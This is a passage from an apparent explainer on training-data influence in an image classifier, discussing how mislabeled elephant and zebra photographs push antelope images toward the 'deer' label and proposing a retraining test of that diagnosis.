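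The network's choice of "deer" over "antelope" depends on the difference between the two logits, so a low "antelope" logit alone does not explain it. With weights fitted to the labels, an elephant photograph lowers both logits for similar test images, each in proportion to the probability the network gives that class for the photograph. If those probabilities are 0.10 for "antelope" and 0.02 for "deer", the photograph lowers the "antelope" logit more and so pushes similar test images towards "deer". If both are 0.05, it lowers the two logits equally and does not affect the choice between them.

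The four images are flawed, since each shows an animal that its label omits. Yeh and colleagues suggest removing such confusing images or training the network to give an image several labels, but they don't report retraining the network with either change. To test the diagnosis, one could correct or remove the four images and others like them, retrain the network several times, and count how many of the 12 antelopes it still labels as deer. Removing the same number of ordinary zebra and elephant photographs would provide a comparison.
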